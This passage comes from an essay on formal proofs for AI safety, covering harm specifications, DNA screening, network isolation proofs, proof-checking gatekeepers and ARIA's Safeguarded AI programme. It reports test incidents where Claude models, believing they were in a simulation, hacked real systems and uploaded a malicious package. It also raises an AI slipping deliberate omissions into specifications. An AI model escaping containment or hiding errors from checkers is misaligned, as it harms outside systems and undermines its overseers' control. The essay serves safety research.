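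Omohundro's better answer, which he also gives to the halting problem, is that people can design systems to be provably safe. This works for a braking car and a computer chip because engineers can leave out whatever they can't model. They can't do that with the human immune system, which nobody designed.

Dickson also objects that the data about the starting situation are too poor. A proof can use a range instead of exact measurements. The robot theorems allowed for sensor errors in this way, and the robot needed some extra distance as a result. In other systems the ranges grow until they are useless. Suppose 100 people have a disease, and each patient infects between 0.9 and 1.1 others on average. After 50 rounds of infection, the number of new patients per round could be anywhere from less than one to nearly 12,000. A theorem that gave this range would be true but wouldn't help anybody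 decide what to do.

The harms people fear most from advanced AI, such as new diseases or the manipulation of whole populations, are more like the outbreak than the car.

### What counts as harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. They acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalize in general. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions, and in particular settings people can agree on a simpler one. For example, the proofs about collision advice for aircraft only had to define a minimum separation between two aircraft.

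Another option is to compare acting with doing nothing, which Ammann's plan mentions as one possible form of specification. In symbols:

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if the system does nothing) ≤ ε.

The comparison makes sense in a hospital. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of dying without a drug and a 2% chance with it. A flat 1% limit on the risk of death would forbid both giving the drug and withholding it, while the comparison allows the drug.

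But the comparison also settles some questions that people would want to argue about. Suppose that without a drug, five patients in 100 die. With it, four of those five recover, but the drug kills one person who would otherwise have lived. Deaths fall from five to two, so the drug passes, although it has plainly harmed somebody. Doctors give such drugs, with consent and after discussing who should take the risk, but the formula includes none of that. Using "nothing" as the baseline can be just as troublesome. If an agent running a power grid does nothing, the result may be a blackout, and almost any reckless action will look good by comparison.

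Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation. Ammann's programme includes research on how to combine the views of people who disagree about risk.

Defining harm may also require knowledge of other people's systems. Suppose an agent has permission to send ordinary queries to databases on the internet, and one old server has an undiscovered bug that destroys its data after a certain sequence of harmless-looking queries. A proof that the agent never triggers the bug would need a world model that includes the code of that server and every other server the agent might contact. A rule against contacting any of them would be safe but would make the agent useless for its job.

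This example involves only software, and its code and hardware fully determine how it behaves. Even the formal rules for a customer-service agent missed parts of the written policy, although the policy was for one company and its writers knew what they wanted.

### Screening DNA orders

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines is a good test case because the input is simple. A DNA order is a sequence written in four letters, and a harmful order could do enormous damage. What could a machine prove about an order before making the DNA?

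The easiest specification is that the order contains no stretch matching an entry in a list of known dangerous sequences. A program can compare every position in the order with every entry, and a loop invariant like the one for finding the largest number shows that the program never skips a comparison. For orders of 1,000 letters, the theorem would cover about 10⁶⁰² possible strings. AI provers that have verified whole cryptographic libraries should be able to prove this easily.

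Different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, so comparing letters isn't enough. The program can also translate each order into proteins and compare those. The translation follows a fixed table, so the check is still an exact calculation that a proof can cover.

No table shows what every protein does in the body. A protein that resembles nothing on the list could still be dangerous, and predicting its effects requires biological knowledge that is incomplete. A neural network could estimate the danger, and a theorem could establish that the machine never makes anything the network scores above a threshold. But the guarantee would cover only the score, and how well the score reflects actual danger would depend on the experiments used to train and test the network.

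Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA proved safe for humans, which is a much stronger requirement. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that biologists recently discovered RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into regular shapes, and that they have little idea what it does. He adds that the calculations would involve quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do now.

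With AI, it may take less than a thousand years. But a better understanding of biology still wouldn't be enough to determine whether a sequence is safe, because that depends only partly on the sequence itself. The same viral fragment could be used in a vaccine or in an attack. The specification would also have to cover what the customer intends to do, what else the customer has, and who might be exposed.

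The cautious version of guaranteed safe AI avoids some of these problems. A machine could make only sequences that experts have already approved, such as the gene for human insulin. The proof is then easy again, and the main thing to trust is the list of approved sequences. But researchers often need DNA that nobody has made before, so this restriction would hinder their work.

A practical system would probably combine these methods. The program would reject known dangers and approve known harmless orders, and human experts would decide the rest. A proof could then establish that the machine never makes an order that skipped this process. This guarantee would be valuable because it would hold against a hacker or a dishonest AI inside the company. However, it would cover only whether the process was followed, and the experts could still approve a dangerous order.

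### A simulation connected to the internet

A false assumption about the world can be much simpler than a gap in biology. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recalls disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents involving Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

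These tests did not rely on a proof of isolation, but a simple example shows what would have happened to one. Suppose the world model contains three machines, one for the agent and two for it to attack, connected only to each other. The theorem is that no sequence of commands can affect any other machine. The agent initially controls only its own machine. Each command can reach only machines connected to those the agent already controls, and every connection leads to one of the three. By induction, the agent can never reach any other machine.

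This proof is correct and holds however ingenious the attacker is. But the real network had one more connection than the proof assumed, so the agent could get out without contradicting the proof. If one test set-up in a thousand has a mistake like this, the actual risk could be as high as about one in a thousand, even with a proved limit of one in a billion.

An engineer could have discovered the connection in a few seconds by trying to open a public website from the agent's machine. Engineers could also generate the world model from the network's actual settings instead of their plan, and rerun the proof whenever the settings change. This would catch any error that appears in the settings, but not a physical error such as a cable in the wrong socket.

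As a further defence, Ammann's plan includes checking a system's observations against the world model while the system runs. The monitors for cars do this when they detect a wet road. In the network example, a reply from a fourth machine would show at once that the model was wrong, and the monitor could cut the connection. But the first message to a stranger's server may already have done the damage, so it would be safer to block unknown addresses before sending anything.

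The incidents also show why a rule about commands alone isn't enough. Breaking into a company's server was a serious harm, but the agent might have typed the same command to break into a practice machine, which was its task. The harm depended on where the command went. The testers couldn't rely on the models to notice the difference, because Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

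### Proofs about things that people buy

A developer can send a program with a proof about it, and the recipient can check that the proof applies to that program. Dickson objects that this doesn't work for physical devices. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't crash. A buyer can check a proof about a drone's design, but can't tell from it whether the factory used the right motors or whether a propeller has cracked since.

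Omohundro's hopes rest on hardware with provable protections, which could put firm limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. He also imagines networks of sensors that reveal nothing unless they detect a specified event, such as a secret AI project. Rival countries could then inspect each other without giving away other secrets.

In his plan, Ammann treats the link between proof and device as an open research problem. A regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system under review. Cryptography could help with the digital part, for example by letting a chip identify the program it is running. An inspector would still need to check the physical parts every year for faults such as a worn brake or a cracked propeller.

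Protected hardware also restrains only the AI systems that run on it, so no theorem would cover an AI on hidden, unprotected machines. Omohundro acknowledges that his long-term plan would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that is the most dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them worldwide.

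### Tools, agents and gatekeepers

Some advocates of proofs would avoid general-purpose agents altogether and use AI to write ordinary software that people can verify. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but gives two reasons why it can't replace work on AI safety. First, explicit programs can't compete with machine learning on many of the tasks machine learning does best. Second, a user can easily turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

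Omohundro proposes using a proof checker so that an AI's proposals take effect only if they come with valid proofs. LeanGuard does something similar for a shop's refunds, but for a robot in a crowded street, the conditions to be proved would require a world model, with the problems that brings. Also, nobody can compel the owner of a private robot to include the checker.

### Why ARIA changed its plans

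The most ambitious attempt to build such a checker was Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Ammann now directs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, published the first plan in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which would allow an action only after verification.

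In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million to fund a machine-learning team that would train AI systems to use the programme's tools. David Dalrymple, the programme director at the time, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general models would soon have most of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that the judges would probably have chosen no winner.

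The May 2026 plan moves the £18 million to the tools themselves. Ammann's second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires between their sites but now often use the internet, which gives attackers a way in. He also expected faster feedback from software than from physical systems, which matters if there is little time.

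The programme's bet on AI provers succeeded earlier than planned, and the political part of its strategy went badly. Neither reason is an admission that harm and the world can't be formalized. But the choice of cybersecurity fits the critics' arguments, because the world model for a firewall consists mostly of code, processors and network traffic, and its specification can be a list of who may connect to what.

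Ammann still wants to extend the work to power grids, transport and medical devices. The programme is developing a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physical motion and chance, but it is due to end in late 2027. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the plan suggests that verifiers may have to check only that the parts of a model agree with each other, which is possible even when nobody knows whether the model is correct.

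Ammann also doubts that the programme can do entirely without trustworthy AI. The kernel can reject a bad proof written by a machine, but if the machine also helps write the specification and the world model, an error or deliberate omission in them can pass every check, and people have to find it by reading. Her plan therefore puts a lot of effort into tools that help people question a specification, for example by showing surprising cases it allows. How much people can delegate to the AI depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, which is the problem the proofs were supposed to help with.

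### Securing what can be defined

Other researchers have proposed similar targets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its examples include proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, and that limits on sending data out always apply. The agenda accepts that verification can't eliminate every risk, but argues that securing only the properties people can define would still remove many of the openings an AI agent could exploit.

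One project funded under ARIA's new direction applies this to the software that runs language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a collaboration that includes Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. When many people use a language model at once, the server saves time by processing their requests together and reusing earlier work when requests begin with the same text. These shortcuts complicate the program, and a mistake could change an answer or mix up two users' data. The Keystone team wants to prove that the fast server computes the same function as a simple mathematical description of the model.

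Here the world model is small and the specification is exact, because the simple description defines the right output for every input. If the project succeeds, users will know that the server runs the model faithfully, but the theorem would also hold for a model that gives dangerous advice.
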